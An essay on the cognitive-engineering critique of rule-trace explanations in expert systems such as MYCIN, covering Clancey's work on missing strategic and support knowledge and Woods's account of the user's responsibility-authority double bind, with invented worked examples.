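# The Cognitive Engineering Critique of Rule-Trace Explanations in Expert Systems

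## Expert systems, explanations and the people who used them

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a specialist field by applying knowledge its builders recorded from human experts. Researchers built the best-known examples in the 1970s and 1980s, for jobs such as diagnosing infections or working out the structure of an unknown chemical. Many of these programs could also explain their advice. If a user wanted to know why the program had asked a question or how it had reached a conclusion, it gave a rule trace, which restated in order the rules it had applied or was trying to apply.

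Some of the people who built expert systems came to think that even an entirely accurate rule trace was a poor explanation for most of its readers. Researchers who studied people working with these systems reached a similar view. Their complaint was that a correct record of what a program did can differ from what a person needs to know before acting on the result.

### How a rule-based program reaches a conclusion

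The most closely documented expert system is MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of its creators, edited the project's history, *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984). Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into a knowledge base, which holds facts and associations about a subject, and an inference engine, the procedure that applies them to a case. MYCIN's knowledge base consisted mostly of if-then rules. Each had a premise of one or more conditions and a conclusion to draw if the premise held.

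An invented program that advises householders about damp walls will show how this works. It has three rules:

- Rule 1: If the damp patch gets worse after rain, and the outside wall is in poor condition, then rain is coming through the wall (0.7).
- Rule 2: If the mortar crumbles when scraped, then the outside wall is in poor condition (0.8).
- Rule 3: If the patch is more than a metre above the floor, then rain is coming through the wall (0.4).

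The number after each rule is a certainty factor. On MYCIN's scale, +1 meant that a statement was certainly true, −1 that it was certainly false, and 0 that there was no evidence or the evidence balanced out. A rule's factor gives the strength of its conclusion when its premise is certain.

The program works by backward chaining, which means it starts from a goal and looks for facts that would establish it. Here the goal is to determine whether rain is coming through the wall. Rules 1 and 3 bear on that, and the program takes Rule 1 first. No rule can settle whether the patch gets worse after rain, so the program asks the householder, who answers yes. Rule 2 can settle the condition of the outside wall, so that becomes a new goal, which leads the program to ask about the mortar. The householder answers yes again. The program then goes on to Rule 3 and asks how high the patch is. So far the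 householder has seen only three questions, about rain, mortar and height, with nothing on the screen to connect them.

If the householder is sure of all three answers, Rule 2 gives a factor of 0.8 to the conclusion that the wall is in poor condition. In the scheme Shortliffe sets out in *Details of the Consultation System*, a premise is only as certain as its least certain condition, so Rule 1's premise also gets 0.8, and its conclusion gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Rule 3 contributes 0.4. Two positive factors X and Y combine as X + Y(1 − X), which here comes to 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74. If a condition came out at 0.2 or below, MYCIN abandoned the rule without checking the remaining conditions, which saved the user some pointless questions.

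That 0.74 is not a probability, though it looks like one. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the chapter on how MYCIN's builders arrived at the scheme, describes most factors as a mixture of likelihood and the harm a mistake would cause. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, because missing it would be dangerous. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the factors' original definition was also inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders conceded that their attempted justification had been flawed and suggested reading the factors as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion. These problems did little harm to MYCIN's advice, which hardly changed if an expert wrote 0.7 instead of 0.8. But they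 matter for explanation, because a reader who sees a rule's exact number in a trace still cannot tell how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects caution.

### What MYCIN was for, and why it had to explain itself

MYCIN advised physicians on which antibiotics to give patients with serious bacterial infections. A laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify the organism, and a very ill patient cannot wait, so the physician has to choose based on partial clues such as how the bacteria look under the microscope, where in the body the sample came from, and what else is wrong with the patient. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the antibiotic treatment of 340 patients at a community hospital. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

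The intended users were practising physicians who had no infectious-disease specialist available. MYCIN displayed questions on a terminal, the physician typed short answers, and after about fifty questions the program printed the likely organisms and a recommended drug with its dose. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule in both code and English. Under this rule, if an organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and gives a negative result on a standard staining test, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The program eventually had about 500 rules.

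MYCIN's explanation facility, with its two typed commands, WHY and HOW, grew partly out of debugging. Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule under consideration, in code, so that he could see what the program was doing. At the project's weekly meetings, the group realised that the same display, translated into English, would help justify the program's questions to a physician. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, which recounts this history, ends with five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

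Explanations had an obvious use in debugging, because builders add rules a few at a time and have to find the rule responsible when the advice goes wrong. It also seemed natural that students could learn from the rules, since they had come from experts. The group also thought that users who learned something from a consultation would be more likely to come back.

Acceptance mattered most for a program meant for hospitals. Scott, Clancey and colleagues begin *Methods for Generating Explanations* by claiming that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. The project's early list of conditions for acceptance by physicians, reprinted in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, gives explanation a more specific purpose, which is to teach users enough about the program's reasoning to decide whether to follow its recommendation. A physician is morally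 and legally responsible for the treatment, whatever the program recommends.

The designers at first knew little about what physicians needed. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* acknowledges that the early list rested largely on the group's own intuitions and on watching earlier medical programs fail to catch on; formal surveys of physicians came later. The group had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, although studies had found the program's decisions excellent. MYCIN therefore supplied good evidence that rules could produce expert advice, but no evidence from ward use about whether replaying those rules helped physicians who were treating patients.

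### Three things a user can mean by "why"

When the expert system asks whether the damp patch is more than a metre above the floor, the householder might type "why?" The word could mean at least three things.

The question could mean *which step is this?* The answer is then that the program is trying to apply Rule 3, and that a patch above a metre would be evidence of rain coming through the wall. This answer is the rule trace, which the program can produce from information it already has.

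A user who asks "why?" could be asking why a step is reasonable, such as what the height of a damp patch has to do with rain. Water that soaks up from the ground seldom climbs much beyond a metre, so a patch higher than that probably has some other source. This justification isn't part of Rule 3, and the program reaches the same conclusions without it. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations before trying to use its rules for teaching, calls facts of this sort "support knowledge" in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

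The householder could also mean *why are you asking me this now?* Height is the easiest of the three things to check, so it is odd that the program first sends the householder outside to scrape the mortar. A surveyor who worked in that order would presumably have a plan, and stating it would be a strategic explanation. The damp program has no plan, and asked about height last because Rule 3 comes after Rule 1. According to Clancey, MYCIN similarly tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was simply the order in which people had entered them. Authors had often chosen the order of conditions within a rule deliberately, but MYCIN kept no record of their reasons.

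Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) similarly divides the explanation facilities of the period into reasoning traces, strategic explanations and "deep" explanations, which draw on a causal model of the subject. The last two need knowledge that a set of rules can work without. MYCIN's WHY command had one fixed meaning, roughly "how is this information useful?", and Clancey notes that Randall Davis, who developed the facility, had already pointed out in 1976 that the program lacked the knowledge to answer the question in any other sense.

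Three is a simplification, because the MYCIN group found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what had already come out about the patient and what the two sides had discussed before. In the 1970s the group thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, prefers to call it a design rationale composed after the fact. It helps later readers see why someone wrote the rule, and improve it, but it does not prove the rule right.

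### Fidelity and usefulness

An explanation can therefore be judged separately on fidelity and usefulness. Fidelity is how accurately it reflects what the system did to reach its answer. Usefulness is whether a given reader can use it, for example to find a faulty rule, learn the subject, or tell good advice from bad.

MYCIN's traces did well on fidelity because its explanations were translations of the rules it had executed. As a consultation ran, the program recorded each goal, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded. Scott and colleagues, however, accept printing the rules as an explanation provided that the rules adequately show why the program acted.

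Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who reads it. Wallis and Shortliffe, who worked on fitting MYCIN's explanations to different users, point to its rule for prescribing the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The rule does not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. An expert already knows this, but a novice sees an accurate statement of the rule without learning why it calls for two drugs.

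Some three decades after MYCIN first appeared in print, *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) defined explaining something as presenting it so that the receiver understands it and finds that it meets their expectations. The review also repeats a warning that an explanation badly fitted to its user may be worse than none. The part about expectations seems the weaker half of the definition, since an explanation can satisfy people without helping them. Southwick wrote that some explanations leave a user happy with a conclusion but without the information needed to refute it. He proposed judging an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. That is a more demanding standard than acceptance, and surely the right one for a physician who will answer for the outcome.

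A useful explanation can still hide a program's errors if it doesn't describe what the program did. A page from a surveyor's manual might teach the householder far more about damp than any rule trace, while describing steps the program never took. Suppose someone entered Rule 3 wrongly, with "less than a metre" in place of "more than a metre". The manual page would not reveal the mistake, but the trace would show it in plain English, and a surveyor would spot it at once. The householder, who has never heard that ground water stops at about a metre, would see nothing wrong with the rule.

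### Cognitive engineering and the language model

Cognitive engineering, also called cognitive systems engineering, is the study and design of tools for the thinking that people do at work. Its researchers observe people such as control-room operators, pilots and repair technicians on the job, and ask what they have to notice, work out and decide, and whether the equipment helps. They judge an explanation by how well it helps the person do their job, whereas a programmer can check it against the program's internals. They also judge person and machine by their combined performance, as a joint cognitive system. If a program gives good advice nine times in ten, somebody has to catch the tenth case, and that is when the user most needs the explanation to help.

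A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Many current models write a step-by-step text, called the reasoning transcript, before giving an answer, and users see it in full or in summary. The model generates the transcript in the same way as the answer, whereas MYCIN compiled its traces from a log of the rules it had executed. Researchers therefore need to test whether a transcript accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, which was hardly necessary for MYCIN's traces.

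Most discussion of these transcripts has been about that test. Experience with expert systems is a reason to doubt that passing it makes a transcript a good explanation, because those systems' explanations were criticized even though the accuracy of the record was seldom in dispute. Can an accurate account of a machine's steps still fail as an explanation, and does that failure recur today?

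## MYCIN: what replaying the rules left out

When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the program could explain itself only by showing a single rule. A physician could type RULE to see the rule behind the current question. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an essay by Gorry from the same year raised the group's ambitions. Gorry had worked at M.I.T. on a program that gave advice about kidney failure, and his standard for such programs went well beyond showing one rule. He argued that they had to give their reasons in terms a physician could understand, and had to identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that an expert could correct them.

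Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, added HOW, and had both commands read from the history tree, the program's record of the consultation. Each new goal sits one level below the rule that led to it. WHY moves up the tree from the current question to the rule that uses the answer and the goal that rule serves. Typing WHY again moves up another level. HOW moves down from a fact to the rules or the typed answer it came from.

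In a dialogue that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician asks WHY, MYCIN displays a rule with four conditions. The three about the organism's staining, shape and tolerance of oxygen already hold. If the fourth also holds, meaning the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria (certainty factor 0.8). The physician then asks HOW MYCIN established the organism's tolerance of oxygen, and it names the rule it used. When asked the same about the staining, it replies that the physician supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

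The English was a mechanical translation of the code, and sometimes read that way. A second WHY in the same dialogue produces a rule requiring two organisms to "agree with respect to the following properties: air conformation", which probably told most physicians little.

The program could also explain some things it had not done. If a user asked after the consultation why it had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, found one, and reported that the rule required a round organism, but this one was rod-shaped. This answer took extra reasoning because the history tree did not record rules the program had never tried.

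All this is close to ideal for someone repairing the program. If MYCIN names the wrong organism, the builder can use HOW to trace the conclusion to the rules behind it, and each rule to its conditions, until reaching one that is false. Both medical experts and programmers found the explanations valuable for debugging, and the group carried the facility over almost unchanged into EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge, for use in other fields. But a trace can only display rules that somebody wrote. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, mischievously told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it.

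### Asking WHY three times

The dialogue that Clancey chose for his analysis concerns a patient, J. Smith, with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. At question 23, MYCIN asks whether Smith is a "compromised host", which means a patient whose defences against infection are weak. The physician types WHY three times before answering:

1. The first WHY brings up Rule 343. If Smith is not a compromised host, then Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed.
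2. The second brings up Rule 395. If Smith is not immunosuppressed, then Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids, a class of drugs that damp down the immune system.
3. The third brings up Rule 543, the "steroids rule". If the infection is meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1). MYCIN notes that the first three conditions already hold.

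The physician answers no. Rule 343 then applies, which lets Rule 395 apply. This makes the fourth condition of Rule 543 false, so the program drops Rule 543. If the physician later asks whether MYCIN considered steroids, the program replies that it had already found this condition to be false. By asking further questions, the physician can trace this result back through Rule 395 to question 23.

This record is accurate, and some of it is helpful. The physician learns that a broad question about Smith's defences is being used in place of a narrow one about steroids. A physician who had forgotten that steroid treatment counts could then correct the answer.

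But the physician cannot find out why steroids point to those three bacteria rather than others, why MYCIN begins with the broad question, or why steroids came up now rather than, say, after a question about alcohol. These gaps have different causes, which researchers distinguished only when they tried to teach from the rules.

### Teaching from the rules

Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule barred giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

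Clancey could not avoid the difficulty in his next project, GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students to diagnose infections using MYCIN's rules. As he describes in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, the student plays the consultant. GUIDON gives the patient's age, sex and laboratory reports, and the student asks for whatever else seems relevant. The program compares the student's requests and conclusions with MYCIN's in the same case, and comments when the student goes wrong.

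MYCIN could teach only passively, because a student would have had to type an exhaustive series of WHYs and HOWs to uncover its reasoning. An active tutor such as GUIDON has to choose what to bring up. About 20% of MYCIN's 450 or so rules typically contributed to the conclusions in a case, while hundreds of others failed because some condition was false. The trace listed all of these rules without indicating which ones a student should think about. When a student asked for facts in a different order from MYCIN, GUIDON had no good basis for saying whether MYCIN's order was better.

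Teaching is also a harder test than advising. A physician treating a patient can take a step on trust if the recommendation looks sensible, but a student will have to manage the next case alone. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls tutoring a "forcing function" because it obliged the builders to spell out how the rules fitted together. The group had assumed that a knowledge base good enough to solve problems would be good enough to teach from. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists this among the assumptions that turned out to be false.

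### Why a rule is right

The 1983 journal version of Clancey's analysis returns to the tetracycline rule, which contains only the instruction not to give the drug to patients under eight. The causal chain behind that instruction combines chemistry and social convention. Tetracycline settles in growing bone, which permanently discolours the teeth, and people consider blackened teeth undesirable, so physicians avoid the drug. MYCIN needs only the patient's age and the instruction to prescribe correctly, and it can print only those.

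Someone who knows only a rule's condition and conclusion can follow the rule but cannot tell when to break it. A physician who knows that tetracycline is withheld from young children because it discolours their teeth may decide to give it anyway when a severe infection could kill the child.

MYCIN's builders could attach a justification to a rule, along with its author, date and references to the literature. The program could print these notes but made no other use of them, so they served only as comments.

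Longer notes would have raised the problem of where to stop. Clancey observes that explaining how tetracycline settles in the bone, and which molecules are involved, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonding, yet most people are satisfied to hear that the drug discolours teeth. The explanation has reached something familiar, since they already accept that discoloured teeth are bad.

From this he concluded that explaining a rule often means moving to more general ideas instead of finer detail. One MYCIN rule links a very low white blood cell count to *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*. To explain it, a teacher would say that a low count is a sign of a suppressed immune system, that such a patient is a compromised host, and that compromised hosts fall ill from bacteria that normally live in the body harmlessly, including these three. The student now has a pattern that also covers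 the steroids rule. MYCIN had no such pattern, and its knowledge base did not even record explicitly that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Clancey describes a test of the idea, a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as stages of an infection: a bacterium enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule links alcoholism to meningitis caused by *Diplococcus*, a common bacterium of the mouth and throat. The program explained this rule by stating that alcoholic patients can inhale secretions from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their defences are weak. Readers still had to know that *Diplococcus* lives in the throat and can travel through the blood from the lungs to the brain's membranes, which is reasonable to expect of a medical student but not of a patient.

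Many rules need no such treatment. If a rule states that male patients are not pregnant, it is enough to say that this is a fact about the world. Causal rules are the ones readers cannot understand without further explanation.

A justification can also help people remember a rule even if it is false. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which reminded them that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited that account, but Clancey still considers it a useful aid to memory. It is presumably a poor guide to when the rule fails.

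### What the order of things concealed

Rule 535, the "alcoholic rule", shows a different kind of omission. It has five conditions:

1. the infection is meningitis
2. the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial
3. the meningitis is bacterial
4. the patient is over 17
5. the patient is an alcoholic

If all five hold, the cause may be *Diplococcus* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The rule's author included the condition that the patient be over 17 so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child drinks. Clancey calls this a screening clause. It rests on the social assumption that children are not alcoholics, and it has nothing to do with how bacteria reach the brain. Because all five conditions look alike in the printed rule, a reader would naturally suppose that age is part of the evidence, as if adults were more prone to these bacteria.

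The first three conditions, which also open the steroids rule, serve a different purpose, and their order matters. To check whether the infection is meningitis, MYCIN sets a goal of identifying the infection and tries every rule that bears on it. It then checks whether the meningitis is bacterial before considering particular bacteria. MYCIN therefore works from the general to the specific, which Clancey calls top-down refinement. This is a sensible plan, and teachers of medicine do explain it to their students.

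Yet nobody had written the plan down in MYCIN. It existed only because rule authors kept putting their conditions in the same order. To recover it, Clancey had to diagram how the rules called on one another and list the order in which the program settled its goals. The list began with whether there was an infection, moved on to what kind it was and whether the laboratory's cultures were reliable, and ended with which bacteria the treatment should cover. MYCIN could not have told a physician why it checked for meningitis before checking for bacteria, although there was a good reason for that order.

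Other questions came in an order that had no medical reason behind it. In one consultation Clancey reproduces, MYCIN asks whether the patient has ever had surgery, and then whether it was neurosurgery. That order makes sense, since nobody has had neurosurgery without having had surgery. MYCIN then asks about crowded living conditions, alcoholism, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, a throat inflammation called epiglottitis, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. No line of reasoning connects one of these topics to the next, though a physician might look for one. Each question belongs to a rule about a possible cause, and MYCIN ran those rules in the order they had been entered.

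Improving the explanation facility could not have fixed this. An honest reply to "why are you asking this now?" would have been that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543, and any medical reason the program gave instead would have been made up. To give a better answer truthfully, the program would have needed better reasons for choosing its questions.

Davis had already provided a way to do that with "meta-rules", rules about which other rules to use first. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule had MYCIN try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. But the meta-rule left out the reason for this order, which is that Enterobacteriaceae cause such infections more often and a physician should consider common causes first. Clancey objected that a student would have to guess this principle from separate examples. The builders also had little experience with meta-rules.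 MYCIN tried all the relevant rules anyway, as a precaution, so reordering them had little benefit.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into strategy, support and *structure*, and used Rule 543 to illustrate all three. Structure consists of the classifications used to find the rules a plan needs.

| Layer | What it contains for Rule 543 | What MYCIN had |
|---|---|---|
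| Strategy | Look for facts about the patient that widen the range of possible causes | No stated plan; steroids come up when the program reaches the rule |
| Structure | Steroid treatment can make a patient a compromised host, and compromised hosts get meningitis from unusual organisms | Traces of it, scattered through the conditions of many rules |
| The rule itself | Bacterial meningitis in a patient on steroids suggests *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* or *Pseudomonas* | The complete rule |
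| Support | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection | At most a note to print |

Structure is the least obvious of these, but the others depend on it. The advice to "look for facts that widen the range of possible causes" would suit many kinds of diagnosis and does not mention steroids. To apply it to meningitis, a program needs a record that weak defences widen that range and that steroid treatment is one cause of weak defences. These classifications also help justify the steroids rule by connecting it to the general pattern about compromised hosts.

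With all this in place, the program could answer the questions left over from the Smith dialogue. It could explain that it was asking about Smith's defences because weak ones would add some unusual bacteria to the possible causes. If the physician asked why steroids mattered, it could describe their effect on the immune system. It could also explain that the broad question comes first because a "no" makes the narrower one unnecessary. MYCIN did save the physician that extra question, but only as a by-product of Rules 343 and 395, which look like ordinary medical inferences.

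Clancey applied the framework to several other expert systems of the period, including some outside medicine, and found the same gap. Some represented their strategies more explicitly than others, but none represented support knowledge. In 1993, he thought the framework had held up, but he regretted calling strategies "domain-independent" when he meant that they were general enough to apply in many fields. The wording had led some readers to dismiss the idea of keeping strategy separate from medical facts.

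### Why the experts could not simply fill the gaps

The obvious remedy was to ask the physicians who had supplied the rules for the reasons. Clancey found that they very often could not explain why a rule was right, even one they believed and followed. When they did offer a reason, they gave it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through.

Clancey's explanation is that the steps between a fact and a conclusion hardly vary from patient to patient. Tetracycline discolours every young child's teeth in the same way, so a physician gains nothing by working through the chemistry each time. Clancey doubted that experts had generally once known all the steps and deliberately packed them together, as the common description of rules like MYCIN's as "compiled" knowledge suggests. Some of the underlying theory was incomplete, and experts might never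 have learned other parts of it.

This complicates the criticism of MYCIN. If experts do jump from "steroids" to "perhaps *E. coli*", then Rule 543 fairly represents expert thinking, and a trace that displays it omits none of the expert's conscious reasoning. A newcomer still learns little from it. A justification added later may be medically excellent, but it doesn't describe what the program did or, in many cases, what the expert did.

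Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that the program reasoned through the causes itself, but thought this would often make diagnosis worse. Physicians usually cannot observe how a bacterium got into the body, and tend to infer the route from the diagnosis. Causal knowledge is more useful for checking that a diagnosis is coherent, or for dealing with a case that fits no rule. His example is an outbreak of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that people normally encountered by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Patients in the San Francisco Bay Area fell ill without having made the trip, because freak winds had carried the organism to them. MYCIN's rules could not cover these cases, which a person who understood how the disease spreads could explain.

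So the reasons had to be stored alongside the rules, and someone had to collect them. Reorganising MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN, a successor whose diagnostic strategy was explicit, took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them, to establish what their conditions were for. Clancey also admitted that the approach might turn experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge, a job many would need help with.

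### Did the explanations fail the users?

MYCIN never reached the wards, and few of its intended users ever worked with it, so it is hard to say that its explanations failed them. The best evidence against the explanations comes from the tutoring program GUIDON, but Clancey's 1983 argument rests on a close reading of the rules, not on measurements of what students learned from them.

Students also know less medicine than physicians. A practising doctor who sees the tetracycline rule probably knows about the teeth already and needs only a reminder. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* accepts that the missing reasons did most harm in teaching, where nobody could assume such knowledge. But the physicians MYCIN was meant for were not specialists, and would surely have found some of its rules unfamiliar. There is no good evidence about how well the traces served them.

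A little evidence comes from people who did put questions to the program. In a series of seminars in 1979 and 1980, the Stanford group examined several of MYCIN's inadequate answers and tried to work out what had gone wrong. Missing support knowledge accounted for a large share of the problems. Other answers failed because MYCIN treated each question separately from the ones before it, or because it answered a different question from the one the user meant. The group chose these answers because they were inadequate, so they don't show how often the explanations worked.

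MYCIN's builders gave a mixed assessment of its explanations. *Major Lessons from This Work* states that people seeking advice could generally follow MYCIN's reasoning without difficulty. The same chapter also describes a "minimal explanation system" whose reasons are only as understandable as the rules, some of which are "rather opaque". The criticism is more convincing because the chapter supports it with specific faults, such as rules that mixed strategy with medical detail and were hard to understand in isolation.

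It would be a mistake to blame the explanations for MYCIN's failure to enter routine use. The builders give several other reasons:

- The list of questions grew longer as the knowledge base grew, and few physicians wanted to type anything at all.
- A physician who knew the crucial fact could not volunteer it and had to wait for MYCIN to ask.
- Much of what the program wanted to know was already on other computers in the same building. The group was willing to connect them, but decided that the expense made no sense for a research program.
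- Physicians would rather phone a specialist and talk the case over, and many disliked being put in the position of asking a machine for help.

MYCIN's builders also listed the narrow view it gave of its reasoning among its shortcomings, and physicians they later surveyed rated good explanations highly. But with the same keyboard, MYCIN would have taken too long to use even if its explanations had been perfect. This is the builders' own account, and without a trial on the wards they could not say how much each obstacle would have mattered.

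Clancey later concluded that the group had been wrong to think of experts as people who had knowledge and users as people who lacked it, with the program passing knowledge from one to the other. He wrote that if he had seen this in 1975, he would have taken MYCIN into the medical school before building GUIDON. He would have shown students cases that it handled well, then challenged them to find cases in the clinic that it failed on and to explain why.

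## The computer consultant and the technicians who had to work with it

In 1985 David Woods, then at Westinghouse's research centre in Pittsburgh, argued that the view of users as people who lack knowledge shaped the whole design of expert systems, including the parts that had nothing to do with explanation. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, describes a hypothetical computer consultant and leaves readers to judge how closely real expert systems resemble it. A session runs like this:

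1. The user starts the session.
2. The machine decides what data it needs, and the user supplies them.
3. The machine offers a solution.
4. The user may ask for an explanation, which usually consists of a justification for that solution.
5. The user accepts the solution and acts on it, or overrides it.

This closely resembles a consultation with MYCIN. Builders judge such a machine by whether its solutions are usually correct, and Woods cites a 1979 evaluation of MYCIN's choice of antibiotics as an example.

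Someone also has to observe the world for the machine and carry out its decisions. Designers rarely automate that work, so it falls to the user. Woods writes that designers "use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment". The user gathers data at the start and filters out bad solutions at the end, but takes little part in the reasoning in between.

Woods quotes Finegold's (1984) account of what this was like for integrated circuit designers. They could lay out a circuit themselves or let a program do all of it. If the program finished with five wires still unconnected, the designer was supposed to fix them, but did not know why the program had put everything else where it had, and so had to rethink the entire problem from the beginning.

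Even accepting or rejecting a solution is complicated, because computer consultants often return several possibilities with a number beside each. The "solution" could be the possibility with the highest number or the one that would be most dangerous to miss. Woods adds that these numbers often only rank the possibilities, but the display encourages users to treat the gaps between the numbers as meaningful. MYCIN's certainty factors were easy to misread in the same way.

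### Responsible but not in charge

The user has to answer for the outcome and can, in principle, always override the machine. Woods doubts that this gives the user much real authority when the only practical choices are to accept or reject a finished solution. He calls this a responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person is responsible for a result without effective control over the decisions that lead to it.

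He expected people to escape the bind in one of two ways. Some would reject whatever the machine produced, finding reasons to call it unreliable if they had to. Others would stop overriding it under any circumstances, because the penalty for wrongly overruling an expert machine was too high.

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, describe how a user can be found at fault once the outcome of a case is known. The user may have ignored a correct solution, followed an incorrect one, or rightly distrusted the machine but then failed to solve the problem alone. The user can be faulted in these ways even when the machine's output is called "advice".

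People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally avoid the bind because they hand over both authority and responsibility. A specialist called in on a medical case, for example, typically takes charge of it. Technicians who use the computer consultant give up authority to the machine but are still responsible for the problem.

Written procedures can have the same effect. Woods and colleagues summarise a study by Hirschhorn of a nuclear power plant whose managers, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, required staff to follow every procedure to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so workers were in the wrong whether they departed from a procedure or followed one that proved inadequate. They coped by developing a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". Users of an expert system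 might do something similar by learning which answers to type to get the recommendation they already favour.

A good explanation could ease the bind a little by giving users reasons they could later defend for overriding the machine. A rule trace does this only for users who know enough to see what is wrong with a rule.

### Rejected advice and lost skill

Builders of medical expert systems knew that physicians often declined to use them, but they tended to treat this as a separate problem from the quality of the advice. They tried to make the programs more attractive by adding useful features such as data-entry forms and standard reports. One 1983 proposal was even to let physicians enter facts they considered important but the program didn't use.

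Woods thought this got the problem backwards. He thought users who reject a machine's solutions are very often reacting to poor "cognitive coupling", a bad fit between the person's part in solving the problem and the machine's. His main example is a machine that controls the session. On this reading, the physicians who disliked being unable to volunteer a crucial fact to MYCIN had found a design fault that more attractive forms would not have fixed.

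The argument explains only some of the history. Clancey recalled that after more than a decade none of the programs he had worked on was in routine use, but machine control was only one of the obstacles that MYCIN's builders listed. Users did accept some diagnostic programs. Logan and Kenyon (1992), in *HELPDESK*, describe one for customer-service staff with a reference library and a database of reported faults. The developers' user surveys showed that staff accepted it in everyday use, and the developers credited the close integration of these parts, a gradual introduction and local maintenance. The library and database may therefore matter more than Woods allowed. But acceptance is a poor measure of success, because it also includes users who never override the machine.

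Woods also worried that users might lose their skills. It presumably takes some expertise to recognise a bad solution, and people acquire and keep expertise by solving problems, which the machine now does for them. Engineers already faced this problem with automated control systems, whose operators had to step in when the automation failed but got little practice running the process by hand. Woods posed skill loss among users of expert systems as a research question and offered no measurements of it.

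Some companies had commercial reasons to explain little to their users. Woods had heard developers worry that rule traces would reveal enough for a competitor to build a comparable system. Others dismissed efforts to improve explanations because a technician who learned too much from them might leave and start a competing business. The developers who worried about rule traces evidently believed that the traces conveyed something valuable, at least to a reader who already knew how to build an expert system.

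### Telling right answers from wrong ones

When Woods wrote, very little was known about how well people can spot a machine's mistakes. He suggested that users might notice that an answer looked odd for the type of problem, or remember that the machine usually went wrong in a certain situation.

He proposed in a footnote that the task could be treated with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as picking out a faint blip on a radar screen. In this model, each answer from the machine seems more or less plausible to the user. Right answers tend to seem more plausible than wrong ones, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones. *Sensitivity* is how far right and wrong answers differ in plausibility, and so how well the user can tell them apart. The *response criterion* is how plausible an answer must seem before the user accepts it. It depends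 on what the user stands to lose by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A machine diagnoses 100 faults and gets 80 right. Whenever its user rejects an answer, they work out another, which is right 60% of the time.

Suppose the user accepts 90% of the machine's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The user then accepts 72 right answers and replaces the other 8 with their own, of which 4.8 are right on average. The user also rejects 4 of the 20 wrong answers and corrects 2.4 of them on average. Together, the user and the machine get 72 + 4.8 + 2.4 = 79.2 answers right, slightly fewer than the 80 the machine would get alone.

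Now suppose the user still accepts 90% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. The user then rejects 16 wrong answers and corrects 9.6 of them, and the total rises to 86.4. The machine and the user's own diagnostic ability are the same as before, so the increase comes entirely from the user being better at recognising bad answers.

| Invented user | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct results in 100 cases |
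|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Poor judge, inclined to accept | 90% | 80% | 79.2 |
| Poor judge, more suspicious | 50% | 33% | about 72 |
| Good judge, inclined to accept | 90% | 20% | 86.4 |

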